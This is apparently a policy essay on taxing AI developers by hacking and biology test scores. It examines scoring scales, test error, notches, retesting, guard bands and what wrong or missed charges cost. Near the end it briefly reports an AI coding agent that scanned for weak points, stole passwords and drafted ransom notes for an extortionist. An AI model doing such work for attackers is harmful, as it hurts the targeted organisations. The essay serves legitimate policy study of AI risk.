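| Charge | 4-hour horizon | 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $10m per hour | $40m | $160m |
| $20m per doubling above one hour | $40m | $80m |

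Lewis argues that measuring capability in hours exaggerates the differences between models, because the time people need for a task rises exponentially with how hard they find it. METR's standard estimate of the time horizon was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and just under 5 hours for Opus 4.5. If hours measured capability, that one update would have been a bigger advance than all progress in AI up to and including Opus 4.5. Lewis finds this hard to believe, but accepts that hours may be the better measure of economic value, since employers pay for labour by the hour.

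A legislature might similarly argue that, in hacking, a longer horizon saves an attacker more hours of skilled work. But METR cautions that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over, because a model's failures on longer tasks tend to be more complicated and need more human effort to fix. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, so the hours apply only to the kind of work in the test.

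The ECI and METR's time horizon would produce very different taxes on the same progress. When Epoch launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held, a rise from 150 to 170 would mean four doublings. The tax owed would double if it were charged per ECI point above 130, but would rise sixteenfold if it were charged per hour of time horizon.

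### From scores to expected harm

A corrective tax needs an estimate of harm in dollars, which are on a ratio scale. If the agency could convert test scores into expected harm, it would not have to choose between points, log-odds and hours. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, attempted this in July. For each type of attack, they calculate:

**E[H] = N × P × h**

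N is the number of attempts a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm when it does. The harm due to AI is the total harm with AI minus the total without it, summed over all types of attack. This is then multiplied by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower for access limited to vetted customers, and possibly higher for a model anyone can download.

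Hacking tests provide evidence mainly about P, and P is rarely proportional to a test score. When an attack needs several stages to succeed in turn, their probabilities multiply. A five-stage attack succeeds about 1% of the time if each stage has a 40% chance of success, 3% at 50%, 33% at 80%, and 59% at 90%. A 10-point gain at every stage therefore adds about 2 points to P when each stage starts at 40%, but 26 points when each starts at 80%.

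Results from AISI's simulated company network may show the same effect. GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged 22 of the 32 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. A charge per step would be the same for both developers, but if N and h were also the same, the expected harm from Mythos Preview would be three times as high. With only ten attempts per model, the 95% interval for 2 successes is about 3% to 56%, so the true difference could be much smaller.

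Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model at the level of Mythos Preview would cause an additional 67.9 billion dollars a year in cyber harm. They present this as an illustration, because the attack volumes, success rates and release factors are their own assumptions. The estimate also scales with the world's yearly losses from cybercrime, taken to be 500 billion dollars with a 90% interval of 100 billion to 1 trillion. The uncertainty in that figure alone means the extra harm could be anywhere from 14 billion to 136 billion dollars.

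About 73% of the estimate comes from common crimes such as phishing and simple malicious software, where defenders also use AI. If better defences offset three-quarters of the harm from these crimes, the total would fall to 30.7 billion dollars. Anterola and colleagues are confident only that the harm from public access would exceed 1 billion dollars a year. That may be enough to justify stronger safeguards, but a tax authority would still have to choose among tax bills that differ by a factor of ten.

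For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues use the same equation with casualties in place of dollars and conclude that there is too little evidence to give a number. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that N is effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often attackers complete the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each quantity, but they have no outcomes to check their estimates against.

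Biology test scores do little to fill this gap. The best models score about 52% on a test of practical virology knowledge, compared with about 22% for experts. But an attacker would also have to obtain materials, then produce and spread the agent, which takes physical resources and hands-on skill. If one necessary stage has a 1% chance of success, the whole attack has at most a 1% chance, however well the model plans. Anterola and colleagues think AI design tools and laboratory automation are already weakening these barriers, so even a sound conversion from scores to harm could soon be out of date.

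Anthropic's trials with experts come closer to covering the whole process. Scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A tax bill based on them could fall from one model to the next even if the models did not really differ.

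*What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) makes the more general point that a safety test measures performance under specific conditions, often on a substitute for the task of interest. In one type of test, which Shanghai AI Lab used for its proposed biological threshold, models look for errors that researchers have added to published laboratory protocols. A high score is not direct evidence that a model could help someone work out why an experiment had failed. The two skills probably overlap, which supports using the test as a warning. Setting a tax rate per point would also require knowing how much a model's ability to diagnose failed experiments improves with each point on the test.

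### Charging by band

An ordinal score is enough for a tax with ranked bands, where the legislature sets a fixed sum for each. For the example levy, the bands might be:

| Pass rate | Log-odds | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | Below −1.1 | $0 |
| 25% to just under 50% | −1.1 to just under 0 | $20m |
| 50% to just under 75% | 0 to just under 1.1 | $100m |
| 75% or more | 1.1 or more | $250m |

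If a tax charges a fixed sum for each band of scores, rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves every bill the same, because the band boundaries move with the scores. The example levy's threshold charge is the simplest case, with two bands. The sums are still somewhat arbitrary, but legislators would choose them openly and could base them on rough estimates of harm. Under a rate per point, the people who write the tasks would make much of that choice.

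Bands can also follow recognisable stages of ability. Anterola and colleagues propose a ladder for hacking that goes from helping with a multi-step operation, to finding software flaws alone, to breaking into well-defended targets without help. A model reaches the lowest rung when it completes the whole company-network attack at a detectable rate with a budget of 100 million tokens. This rung does not depend on the paper's dollar estimates. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so they treat the first completions as a real change in what AI could do.

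The lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero, a rule meant to stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result. With the interval used, one success is always enough to meet this rule, so it has no effect. A tax would need a stricter rule, such as a lower end above 5%.

Older models could also mark the boundaries between tax bands. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best openly downloadable model, GLM-5.3, scores as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That comparison relies only on the order of the models and their release dates, so rescaling the scores would not change it. A statute could put a model in the top band if it outperformed a named reference model on the same tasks. The agency would have to keep a working copy of the reference model for as long as the band existed.

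However, bands ignore differences between scores inside them. In the table above, models at 51% and 74% owe the same, while the bills for models at 74% and 75% differ by 150 million dollars. Narrower bands would make the jumps smaller but add boundaries where a small measurement error could change the bill.

### Several hazards in one score

Bands need a ranking, and a tax that covers several hazards may not have one. Suppose model A passes 90% of the hacking tasks and 30% of the biology tasks, while model B passes 65% and 60%. Which of them ranks higher depends on how the agency combines the scores:

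| Method | Model A | Model B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60.0% | 62.5% | B |
| Hacking counts double | 70.0% | 63.3% | A |
| Equal weights, in log-odds | 0.68 | 0.51 | A |

If the legislature set a threshold of 61% and weighted the scores equally, only B's developer would pay. If it set the threshold at 65% and counted hacking double, only A's developer would pay. The log-odds row is more troubling because the order changes even with equal weights. An average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which an ordinal scale does not provide.

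The same problem can occur inside a single test. On FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, Vaintrob describes one model that solved about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of the hardest tier, and another that solved about 60% and 5%. The second model ranks higher unless the hardest tier makes up more than about 57% of the test. Pass rates may therefore not be a fully ordinal measure of ability, since the order can depend on the mix of tasks. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to the limits of a single scale by fitting four separate skills.

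Merging benchmarks into an index still requires choosing weights. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can build an exploit, the code or input that takes advantage of a flaw. Finding the flaw is a separate ability. An index built from existing tests will give more weight to whichever ability is easier to test.

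The simplest way to avoid weighting scores is to set separate bands for each hazard and add up the charges, since dollar amounts can be added even when scores cannot. The legislature would still have to decide how a band in biology compares with one in hacking, but it would do so by setting a charge for each. If it did not want developers to pay twice for one model, it could apply only the higher charge.

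Adding charges works less well for abilities that attackers need in combination, such as finding flaws and building exploits. A legislature might instead place a model in the lower of its two bands for these abilities. That would undercharge a model that can build exploits but not find flaws, because attackers can learn about flaws elsewhere. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from repairs that had not yet reached users, so it did not have to find the flaws itself.

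## How test error changes the amount owed

The score from a single run of the example levy's 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, because both the model's output and the selection of tasks involve chance. The effect of that error on a developer's tax bill depends mostly on whether the bill jumps at a threshold score or rises with each point.

### The same error under the two charges

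Suppose a model's true capability is 48%. Its developer owes nothing under the threshold charge, which starts at 50%. The scores from repeated tests would form a bell curve centred on 48%, and the chance that the developer gets a bill is the share of the curve at or above 50%:

**P(charged) = Φ((c − 50)/s)**

Here c is the true capability, s is the standard error, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard errors from its centre. With c at 48 and s at 3.53 (the unrounded figure), the line is 0.57 standard errors away, and the chance is about 29%. An exact calculation gives 31%, because scores change in steps of one whole task and exactly 100 passes is enough. The bell curve approximation is close enough for the figures below.

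Under the proportional charge, the bill is 2 million dollars times the score in points. It averages 2 × 48, or 96 million dollars, which is the correct amount. Its standard error is 2 × 3.5, or 7 million, so about 95% of bills would fall between 82 and 110 million. The threshold charge on the same model averages 29 million dollars instead of the correct amount, zero, and has a standard deviation of about 45 million.

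The chance of a wrong threshold charge falls quickly with distance from the line:

| True capability | One run | Eight runs, tasks are a sample | Eight runs, tasks are the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 39% | 35% | 13% |
| 48% | 29% | 23% | 1% |
| 45% | 8% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 43% | 2% | 0.4% | Under 0.1% |
| 40% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |

A developer whose model is above the line is as likely to escape a charge it owes as one whose model is equally far below the line is to be charged wrongly. After one run, the developer of a model at 52% escapes the charge 29% of the time. If 20 models were spread evenly between 30% and 70%, the agency would, on average, wrongly charge 0.7 developers a year and fail to charge 0.7 who owed. The treasury would collect about the right total, but some of it would come from companies that didn't owe the charge.

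Bias does not cancel out in this way. If a small token budget lowers every score by 5 points, the threshold charge in effect starts at 55%, and every proportional bill is 10 million dollars too low. An agency that knew the size of the bias could correct for it by lowering the threshold to 45% and adding 10 million dollars to each proportional bill, but only if the bias were the same for every model. The bias from a small token budget differs between models.

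### When accuracy improves incentives

Economists have asked how much a legal system should spend on measuring harm precisely. Kaplow and Shavell (1996), in *Accuracy in the Assessment of Damages*, argue that accuracy does not improve incentives to the extent that people do not know, when they act, how much harm they might cause.

Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, gives the example of a careless driver who cannot know in advance who will be hurt or how badly. One court might award every victim the average loss, while another hires medical and occupational experts to establish each victim's actual loss. The driver expects to pay the same amount in either court and so drives the same way, which means the experts' fees do nothing to prevent accidents.

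The argument also applies well to random error under the proportional charge. A developer that would earn 100 million dollars from releasing the 48% model will release it whether the bill is 96 million for certain or 96 million on average. If it would earn only 90 million, it will not release the model in either case. *Accuracy, Complexity, and the Income Tax* (Kaplow, 1994) likewise concludes that when taxpayers do not mind risk, an error that they cannot predict and that averages zero does not change their incentives.

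Under the threshold charge, the errors do not average out for a single model. The 48% model has an expected bill of 29 million dollars, so a developer that would earn 20 million from it might abandon it even though the law does not tax it. The 52% model has an expected bill of 71 million instead of the full 100 million, so a developer that would earn 80 million might release it even though the full charge would have stopped the release. In Kaplow's analysis of yes-or-no liability, greater accuracy reduces both kinds of mistake. Extra test runs therefore improve developers' decisions under a threshold charge, while under a proportional charge they mainly make the bill less variable.

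The argument also assumes that nobody can predict the error. Developers can run hacking tests themselves, and at AISI's prices a run of 200 tasks costs about 2,000 dollars once someone has written the tasks. A developer can learn its model's capability fairly well, and can learn that the model often needs 20 million tokens for a task on which the agency allows 2.5 million. But it cannot learn whether the sealed tasks happen to suit its model, at least until the first official score arrives. If the agency then reuses the tasks, a developer whose model scored 3 points above the developer's own estimate can expect part of that gap to recur with the next version.

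Errors change taxpayers' behavior when taxpayers can predict them. Kaplow considers an income tax at rate t in which half the taxpayers know they will overpay by a fraction e of their income, and the other half know they will underpay by the same fraction. The economic loss is then roughly proportional to t² + e², so doubling the error quadruples the loss it adds. For a proportional charge on capability, this suggests that the agency should fund better elicitation before more repeated runs, since elicitation errors are the ones developers can predict.

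How the error changes as capability rises matters most. A test that scores every model 10 points too low reduces each bill by 20 million dollars, but another point of capability still adds 2 million. A test that registers only half of each additional point, as one with a small token budget might, is worse because another point of true capability then adds only 1 million dollars to the bill.

Developers would also spend too much on studying the test. Kaplow finds that when taxpayers pay to learn about quirks in how the government measures their income, they gain but society loses, because they use what they learn to respond to the quirks. A developer that paid engineers to design its next model around the token budget would lower its tax without making the model any less dangerous.

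### Small developers

A company with thousands of shareholders, each of whom owns many other stocks, can treat a tax bill that varies by 45 million dollars almost as if it were the average bill, but a start-up cannot. In Kaplow's framework, an inaccurate tax costs people who dislike risk a risk premium, which is the extra amount they would pay to insure against the error.

Suppose a company worth 150 million dollars has a 48% model. Suppose also that losing half of what they own hurts owners equally whether they are rich or poor, a common assumption in economics. The company's owners would then pay about 12 million dollars on top of the average bill of 29 million to avoid the uncertainty of the threshold charge. Owners of a company worth 10 billion would pay only about 100,000 dollars extra. Under the proportional charge, the smaller company's owners would pay about half a million dollars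 extra to avoid the uncertainty.

A developer with 60 million dollars could not pay a wrong threshold bill. If it stayed at 48% and the agency used new tasks each year, it would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one such bill within three years. Random error could therefore reduce the number of small developers even if it left total tax unchanged.

### Clustering below the line

Tax economists call a sudden jump in a tax bill a notch. The closest precedent for a notch based on a test score is the US Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod 2010) studies this tax. Carmakers run a test car on rollers through a city course and a highway course, and measure the exhaust gases to calculate how much fuel it burned. The combined score determines the tax. A car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon was taxed $4,500, and one rated at 14.4 was taxed $5,400.

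Sallee and Slemrod found significantly more cars just on the cheaper side of these steps than chance would produce. Canada introduced stepped taxes and rebates without warning in 2007, and carmakers then modified vehicles close to a step. Before 2001, Britain taxed cars in steps by engine size, which may explain why so many British cars have engines of 1,399 cubic centimetres.

The steps gave carmakers rewards far out of proportion to the benefit. *Buenas Notches* (Slemrod 2013) puts the average reward near a step at 4,720 dollars for each mile per gallon, compared with an ideal of 800 dollars. The changes cost more than they were worth to society, and the net loss was five times as large as the gain that the ideal incentive would have produced.

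People do not always respond to notches. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) used the tax records of everyone who filed a personal income tax return in Pakistan, where crossing into a higher bracket raised the tax rate on a person's whole income. People who earned just above a cutoff could have kept more money by earning less. Many taxpayers clustered below the cutoffs, but about 90% of wage earners in the range just above them did not respond to the notch, nor did 50 to 80% of the self-employed. Ignorance of the rules seems to have been an important reason, but a tax authority probably can't rely on it when companies have 100 million dollars at stake.

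Even attentive taxpayers rarely report income exactly at a tax threshold. In *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions*, Anagol, Davids and colleagues (2022) explain this with a model in which people choose from a few available incomes rather than any income they like. Among small businesses in South Africa, those that paid a tax practitioner clustered more tightly around the threshold. An AI developer might have three or four trained versions of a model to choose from, and the highest-scoring version below the threshold could be several points below it.

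Noise in the test spreads the cluster out further, because a developer whose model is just below the line still has almost a 50% chance of being billed. Suppose each point of hacking ability removed from a model costs its developer $4 million in lost sales. With a perfect test, the developer of a 52% model would remove slightly more than 2 points, lose about $8 million in sales, and avoid the whole charge.

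With a single noisy run, removing a point near the line lowers the expected bill by about 11 million dollars. The saving shrinks as the model gets weaker. The developer would stop at about 45%, where the saving falls to 4 million. It would have spent 28 million and would still face an expected bill of about 8 million, for a total of about 36 million. That is a good deal worse than under the perfect test, but better than an expected bill of 71 million. If the agency averaged eight runs on a fixed task list, the developer would stop at about 48%.

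Noise therefore moves the cluster down and spreads it out, since developers lose different amounts for each point they remove. It also weakens the incentive to bring the most valuable models below the line. If the test were perfect, a developer that loses 40 million dollars per point would take a 52% model below the line. Under the single noisy run, any developer that loses more than about 11 million per point does better to leave the model unchanged. The cluster would therefore consist mostly of less valuable models. Sallee and Slemrod found the opposite among cars, where best-selling models were more likely to sit on the favourable side of a step, probably because the tax applied to every car sold.

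If developers really remove hacking ability, the tax is working as intended, though only for models near the line. It would give the developer of a 40% model almost no reason to reduce it to 30%. Developers might also change their models in ways that lower the test result without removing much hacking ability. Sallee and Slemrod cite Indonesia, where low taxes on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. An AI equivalent would be a model that is bad at capturing flags but good at other kinds of hacking.

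Clustering also makes disputes more common. Slemrod compares a notch to letter grades, where only students near a boundary have a reason to complain, but they complain more vigorously than they would about a single mark out of 100. If ten developers kept their models at 45% to avoid the charge, the agency would still wrongly bill one of them in most years, and that company would have given up revenue to stay below the threshold.

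### Retesting until the score falls

A developer near the line could also save money by asking the agency to test the same model several times and use the lowest score. Suppose the 200 tasks are the legal standard, so the only error is variation between runs, with a standard error of 2.5 points. A model at 52% then has a 21% chance of scoring below 50% on any one run. The chance that at least one of five runs falls below the line is 1 − 0.788⁵, or about 70%, and with ten runs it is 91%. Under the proportional charge, using the lowest of five scores would save the developer only about 6 million of the 104 million dollars it owes.

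Having the agency run the test does not entirely prevent this. A developer could blame a high score on a server fault, and faults are common enough that the agency could not dismiss every complaint. The developer could also submit five nearly identical versions of the model and release whichever scored lowest.

Refunds after a retest look like a fair remedy for unlucky developers, but only developers with high scores will ask for one. Kaplow points out that taxpayers pay to correct an assessment only when the error is against them, so a right to correct unbiased errors brings the expected tax below the stated rate. The results for models 2 points either side of the line depend heavily on how the agency combines the scores:

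| Rule | 48% model charged | 52% model not charged |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 21% | 21% |
| Lowest of five runs | Under 0.1% | 70% |
| Retest on request, new score replaces the old | 4% | 38% |
| Retest on request, average of both scores | 9% | 25% |
| Average of five runs, fixed in advance | 4% | 4% |

If the new score replaces the old one, a model needs a true capability of about 51.4% before its developer is more likely than not to pay, which in effect raises the line by 1.4 points. Averaging the two scores keeps most of the protection for the developer of the 48% model, and far fewer developers of models above the line avoid the tax.

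Averaging five runs for every model works better than running extra tests only on request. Four extra runs would cost roughly $8,000, so the agency has little reason to wait for a complaint. But the number of runs has to be fixed beforehand, because if a developer could stop testing as soon as the average fell below 50%, more models whose true score is above 50% would escape the tax.

The agency could enforce this by registering each test before it starts. The entry would name the exact version of the model, the tasks, the token budget and the number of runs. It would also list the faults that justify discarding a run, and a technician who had not seen the score would decide whether one had occurred. Every other completed run would count. To keep a developer from benefiting by choosing the lowest-scoring of five versions, the agency would base the tax on new runs of whichever version the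 developer released. A version that had scored low by luck would tend to score closer to its true capability on the new runs.

Registration would not cover a developer's private rehearsals on similar tasks. These are less of a problem, because a lucky rehearsal does not lower the official score, unless the developer uses them to find weaknesses in the test.

Running the test five times also helps much less if the law treats the tasks as a sample from a larger pool. In that case the standard error is still 2.7 points, and the 52% model escapes the tax about 23% of the time. Only a retest on new tasks could show that the original selection was unlucky.

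A refund may also come too late for a small developer that could not pay the original bill. Delaying collection until the agency has completed all the registered runs would mostly solve this. For proportional charges, the statute could follow Kaplow's suggestion and allow appeals only when the error is large, perhaps 10 million dollars or more. This minimum would make no difference under the threshold charge, because every wrong bill would be off by 100 million dollars.

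### Smaller steps or a slope

A legislature could reduce the cost of each mistake by replacing the single jump with five steps of 20 million dollars, at 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%. The correct tax on a model at 48% would then be 40 million dollars. After a single run with the 3.5-point standard error, there would be a 29% chance that the bill is 60 million dollars and about a 1% chance that it is 20 million. The standard deviation of the bill falls from 45 million dollars to about 9 million, but small mistakes become more common.

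Steps of 2 points would help less, because one unlucky run could move a model's score across two or three of them. Small steps do not prevent clustering either, since the Gas Guzzler Tax has many steps and carmakers responded to them.

A sloped schedule would remove the jumps, with the charge rising by 2.5 million dollars a point, for example, from zero at 30% to 100 million at 70%. The 48% model would owe 45 million, with a standard error of about 9 million, much the same as with the five steps. But no single task would change the charge by more than 1.25 million dollars, so developers would have little reason to aim for a particular score. A 2008 reform in Pakistan offers some evidence for this. It let wage earners choose a schedule in which the tax rose gradually after each threshold, and Kleven and Waseem found that the clustering at the old notches disappeared.

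The slope again assumes that each percentage point is worth the same amount, which a pass rate cannot establish. That assumption is more plausible between 30% and 70% than over the whole scale, because each point in that range adds nearly the same amount to the log-odds (about 0.048 at either end and 0.040 in the middle). A legislature that rejected even this narrower assumption could keep the five steps, but it would have to accept some clustering of scores below each step.

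## The cost of charging the wrong model and the cost of missing one

If the agency sends a bill whenever a model scores 50% or more, it treats a wrong charge and a missed one as equally bad, though one may do more damage than the other. A developer billed in error might drop a useful product, while a dangerous model the agency misses might help criminals shut down a hospital. The agency should act on weaker evidence if missed models do more damage than wrong bills, and wait for stronger evidence if they do less.

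### When to send the bill

Let p be the probability, given the test result, that a model's true capability is above the line. F is the cost to society of a false positive, and M is the cost of a false negative. If the agency charges, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of error is (1 − p)F. If it doesn't charge, the expected cost is pM. Charging is the cheaper choice when pM is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

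**p > F / (F + M)**

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule that a computer program sorting cases into classes should pick the class with the lowest expected cost. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* uses the same reasoning in medicine. It describes a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He in effect treats a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, since 1/(1 + 4) is 20%.

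If missing a model costs nine times as much as wrongly charging one, the agency should charge once there is a 10% probability that a model's true capability is above the 50% line. To turn that probability into a score, the agency needs an assumption about how common different capabilities are. The simplest is a flat prior, which treats every true capability near the line as equally likely before the test. The probability distribution for the true capability is then a bell curve centred on the score, with a standard error of 3.5 points after one run. A tenth of that curve is above 50% when the score is about 45.5%, or 91 tasks out of 200, so the agency should start charging there. If the cost ratio is reversed, the agency needs a probability of 90% and should start at about 54.5%, or 109 tasks.

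### Guard bands

In engineering, a guard band is the gap between a legal limit and the reading at which an inspector acts. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide for people who check products and instruments against limits, explains that guard bands are needed because the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when a reading is very close to the limit. In one of its examples, police use a radar with a standard error of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only at about 107 km/h or above.

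A guard band reduces one kind of error by increasing the other. The table shows the results for the example levy after a single run:

| Probability required | Cost ratio it implies | Agency charges from | 47% model wrongly charged | 53% model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | M is 9 times F | 45.5% | 67% | 2% |
| 50% | M equals F | 50.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | F is 9 times M | 54.5% | 2% | 67% |
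| 95% | F is 19 times M | 55.8% | 0.6% | 79% |

Requiring 95% confidence, a common standard in science, would miss about 79% of models whose true capability is 53%. That requirement makes sense only if a wrong bill is 19 times as bad as a missed one.

With better testing, the agency can guard against wrongly charging a model and still miss far fewer models that it should charge. If the 200 tasks are the legal standard and the agency averages eight runs, it can be 95% confident that a model is over the threshold when it scores 51.5%, and it misses a model with a true score of 53% only 4% of the time. If the tasks are a sample of hacking tasks in general, eight runs help far less. The agency then needs a score of 54.4% for the same confidence, and it misses the 53% model about 70% of the time.

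The band's position also affects the agency's incentives. A noisier test widens the band, so the agency sends fewer bills and loses revenue if the band is above the line, but collects more if it is below. A legislature that wanted to set the charging threshold below 50% could remove the temptation to test carelessly by fixing the band's width in the statute, based on the accuracy a competent tester can reach.

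Developers will also respond to the band. A model with a true score of 45% has an 8% chance of being charged if charges start at a measured score of 50%. If charges start at 55.8%, the developer can let the true score rise to about 51% with the same chance of being charged. The 95% rule would therefore encourage developers to let models rise into the range just above the legal line, where the agency misses most of them.

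Such clustering makes the flat prior wrong. OIML uses the example of a factory that makes 100 resistors, 90 of which meet the specification, to show how much the mix of items can matter. Inspection with a guard band accepts 84 resistors, of which only about one is faulty, but seven of the 16 it rejects are good.

Suppose that models' true capabilities form a bell curve centred on 45%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 50% is then more likely to have a true capability below 50% than above it. The agency should charge models that score at least about 47% if M, the cost of missing a model, is nine times F, the cost of charging the wrong one. The threshold rises to 52.5% if the costs are equal, and to 58% if F is nine times M. Taking the distribution into account is better statistics, but it would be awkward in court, because whether a developer owed the charge would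 depend partly on how well its competitors' models can hack. With a flat prior, the charge depends only on the developer's own score and the known error of the test.

A proportional charge has no threshold, so the agency can't set a band around one. It could instead add a margin to every score to account for the unequal costs of undercharging and overcharging. If each dollar of undercharging cost society nine times as much as a dollar of overcharging, the best margin after one test run would be about 4.5 points, which would add 9 million dollars to each bill. But when the test has no bias, proportional bills are already correct on average, so the margin would amount to a higher tax.

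### What a wrong charge costs

Most of the 100 million dollars is not part of F, because it passes from the developer to the treasury, where it can lower other people's taxes or fund more public services. F includes the losses to society when people change what they do because of a wrong bill or the fear of one. A developer may abandon or delay a useful model. It may also remove skills that defenders need, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same ability as finding it to break in. Investors may decline to fund a company that one unlucky test could bankrupt. F also includes lawyers' fees and the agency's time on appeals.

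In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss the same two errors for compulsory audits of AI companies. In their case, a false positive is an audit too burdensome for the real risk, and they warn that small start-ups unable to undergo even a light audit might not launch their products. A mistaken tax bill of 100 million dollars would presumably discourage more of them. They mention letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions as one remedy, but note that every such method has its own problems.

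F depends on how large the expected wrong bill already is. Kaplow (2012) points out in *Burden of Proof* that the people who give up a harmless activity are those whose benefit from it is just below the penalty they expect. If the expected wrong bill rises from 2 million to 4 million dollars, the developers who drop out are giving up models worth about 3 million each to them. If it rises from 60 million to 62 million, they are giving up about 61 million each. The first few wrong bills therefore do little damage, as long as they are rare and developers know it.

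### What a missed model costs

M is mainly the harm that the charge would have prevented. Real attacks suggest what that harm could include. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The agent scanned for weak points, stole passwords and data, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to 500,000 dollars each. The demands came to at most 8.5 million dollars, though the victims' full losses could be larger. By November 2025, Anthropic had reported a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group in which AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

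Only part of such harm belongs in M, because a missed charge matters only if the charge would have changed what the developer did. A developer that expects to earn 2 billion dollars from a model will release it whether or not it is billed 100 million. Attackers get the same help either way, unless the developer responds to the bill by making the model less capable. The same is true of F, since that developer would also pay a mistaken bill and release the model. Both costs come mostly from less profitable models and from developers that can cheaply change a model's design.

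The other part of M is false assurance. Customers, insurers and security teams may take the absence of a charge as an official finding that a model is not dangerous. That conclusion would be especially misleading under a 95% rule, because the uncharged models would include most of those at 53%. Publishing every score with its standard error would help, but it would also publicize which models are best at hacking.

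Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten wrongly charged developers abandons a model worth $80 million to the company and its customers. That loss averages $8 million per wrong bill, and appeals and redesign add $2 million, so the cost of a wrong bill, F, is $10 million. Suppose also that one in ten missed developers would have withheld its model if charged, and that each of those models does $900 million more harm than good. The cost of missing a model, M, is then $90 million, and the agency should charge a developer when the probability that its model has the dangerous capability is at least 45.5%.

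Uncertainty about expected harm is much less of a problem for deciding which models to charge than for deciding how much to charge. Estimates of that harm can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If the net harm were 90 million instead of 900 million, M would be 9 million, and the agency should charge models that score 50.2% or higher. This tenfold error changes the threshold by less than five percentage points. The same error in a corrective tax rate would make every bill ten times too high or too low.

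### Charges, bans and irreversible harm

A mistaken charge costs society less than a mistaken ban, because a developer with a valuable model can pay and release it anyway. For example, the agency might wrongly judge five models to be over the threshold, worth $20 million, $60 million, $300 million, $1 billion and $5 billion to their developers. A ban would stop the release of all five, for an average loss of about $1.3 billion. The example levy would stop only the two least valuable, for an average loss across all five of $16 million. Kaplow makes the general point about licences, zoning and drug approvals that a mistaken penalty stops only activities worth less than the penalty, while a mistaken refusal stops them whatever their value.

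This leniency also lets developers of dangerous models pay and carry on. That may be acceptable for fraud or ransomware, where the losses are mostly money and a charge close to the expected harm would stop the releases that do more harm than good. It is much less acceptable for a model that could help someone start a pandemic. Nobody can calculate the right charge, the developer could never pay for the damage, and the revenue could not make up for the deaths.

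Yearly testing makes this worse, because a model released in January might not be tested until December. If the developer has let people download it, taxing the developer later cannot bring back the copies. A missed model can be charged the following year for that year's risk, but this does not help if the harm has already happened.

For irreversible harm, testing models before release, with the power to refuse permission, seems a better tool than a charge. Some of the bills in Congress would let officials block dangerous models. The cost rule still applies, but F rises to about 1.3 billion dollars in the example with five models. M also rises, because a ban would have stopped even models profitable enough to be released despite a charge. If M were 10 billion dollars, the agency should refuse permission once the probability that a model is over the line exceeds about 11%.

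### Deterrence and chilling

Courts already have rules about how strong evidence must be. In American civil cases, the person suing must show that the claim is more likely true than not, which amounts to assuming that F equals M. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Kaplow finds the usual reasons for these standards weak, and suspects that much of the 50% threshold's appeal is that it is the only obvious number between 0 and 100.

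His alternative considers how the standard of proof affects what people do before they reach a court. Accepting weaker evidence raises the expected penalty for harmful acts, which deters some of them, but also for harmless acts that look similar, which chills some of those. The best standard is the one at which relaxing it slightly further would do as much harm through chilling as good through deterrence. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* models this trade-off formally and says that earlier work left out the chilling of desirable behaviour.

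Suppose the agency in the example levy tests each model once and starts charging from 49% instead of 50%. The expected bill for a 52% model rises from $71 million to $80 million, which deters developers whose 52% models are worth an amount in between. The expected bill for a 48% model rises from $29 million to $39 million, which likewise deters developers whose 48% models are worth an amount in between. If a 52% model does $200 million of harm, deterring one saves about $124 million after subtracting its value to the developer. Deterring a 48% model loses about $34 million. The change is worth making unless it deters nearly four times as many 48% models as 52% models.

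This calculation does not use the probability that a particular model is above the threshold. Kaplow argues that such probabilities are directly relevant when an official decides whether to permit something in the future, such as a drug or a merger, because the decision itself prevents the harm. They are a poor guide to setting penalties that work by influencing people in advance. A yearly levy has some features of both. The rule based on F and M is reasonable for models that developers have already built, but a legislature choosing a permanent standard should also consider which models developers will build under it.

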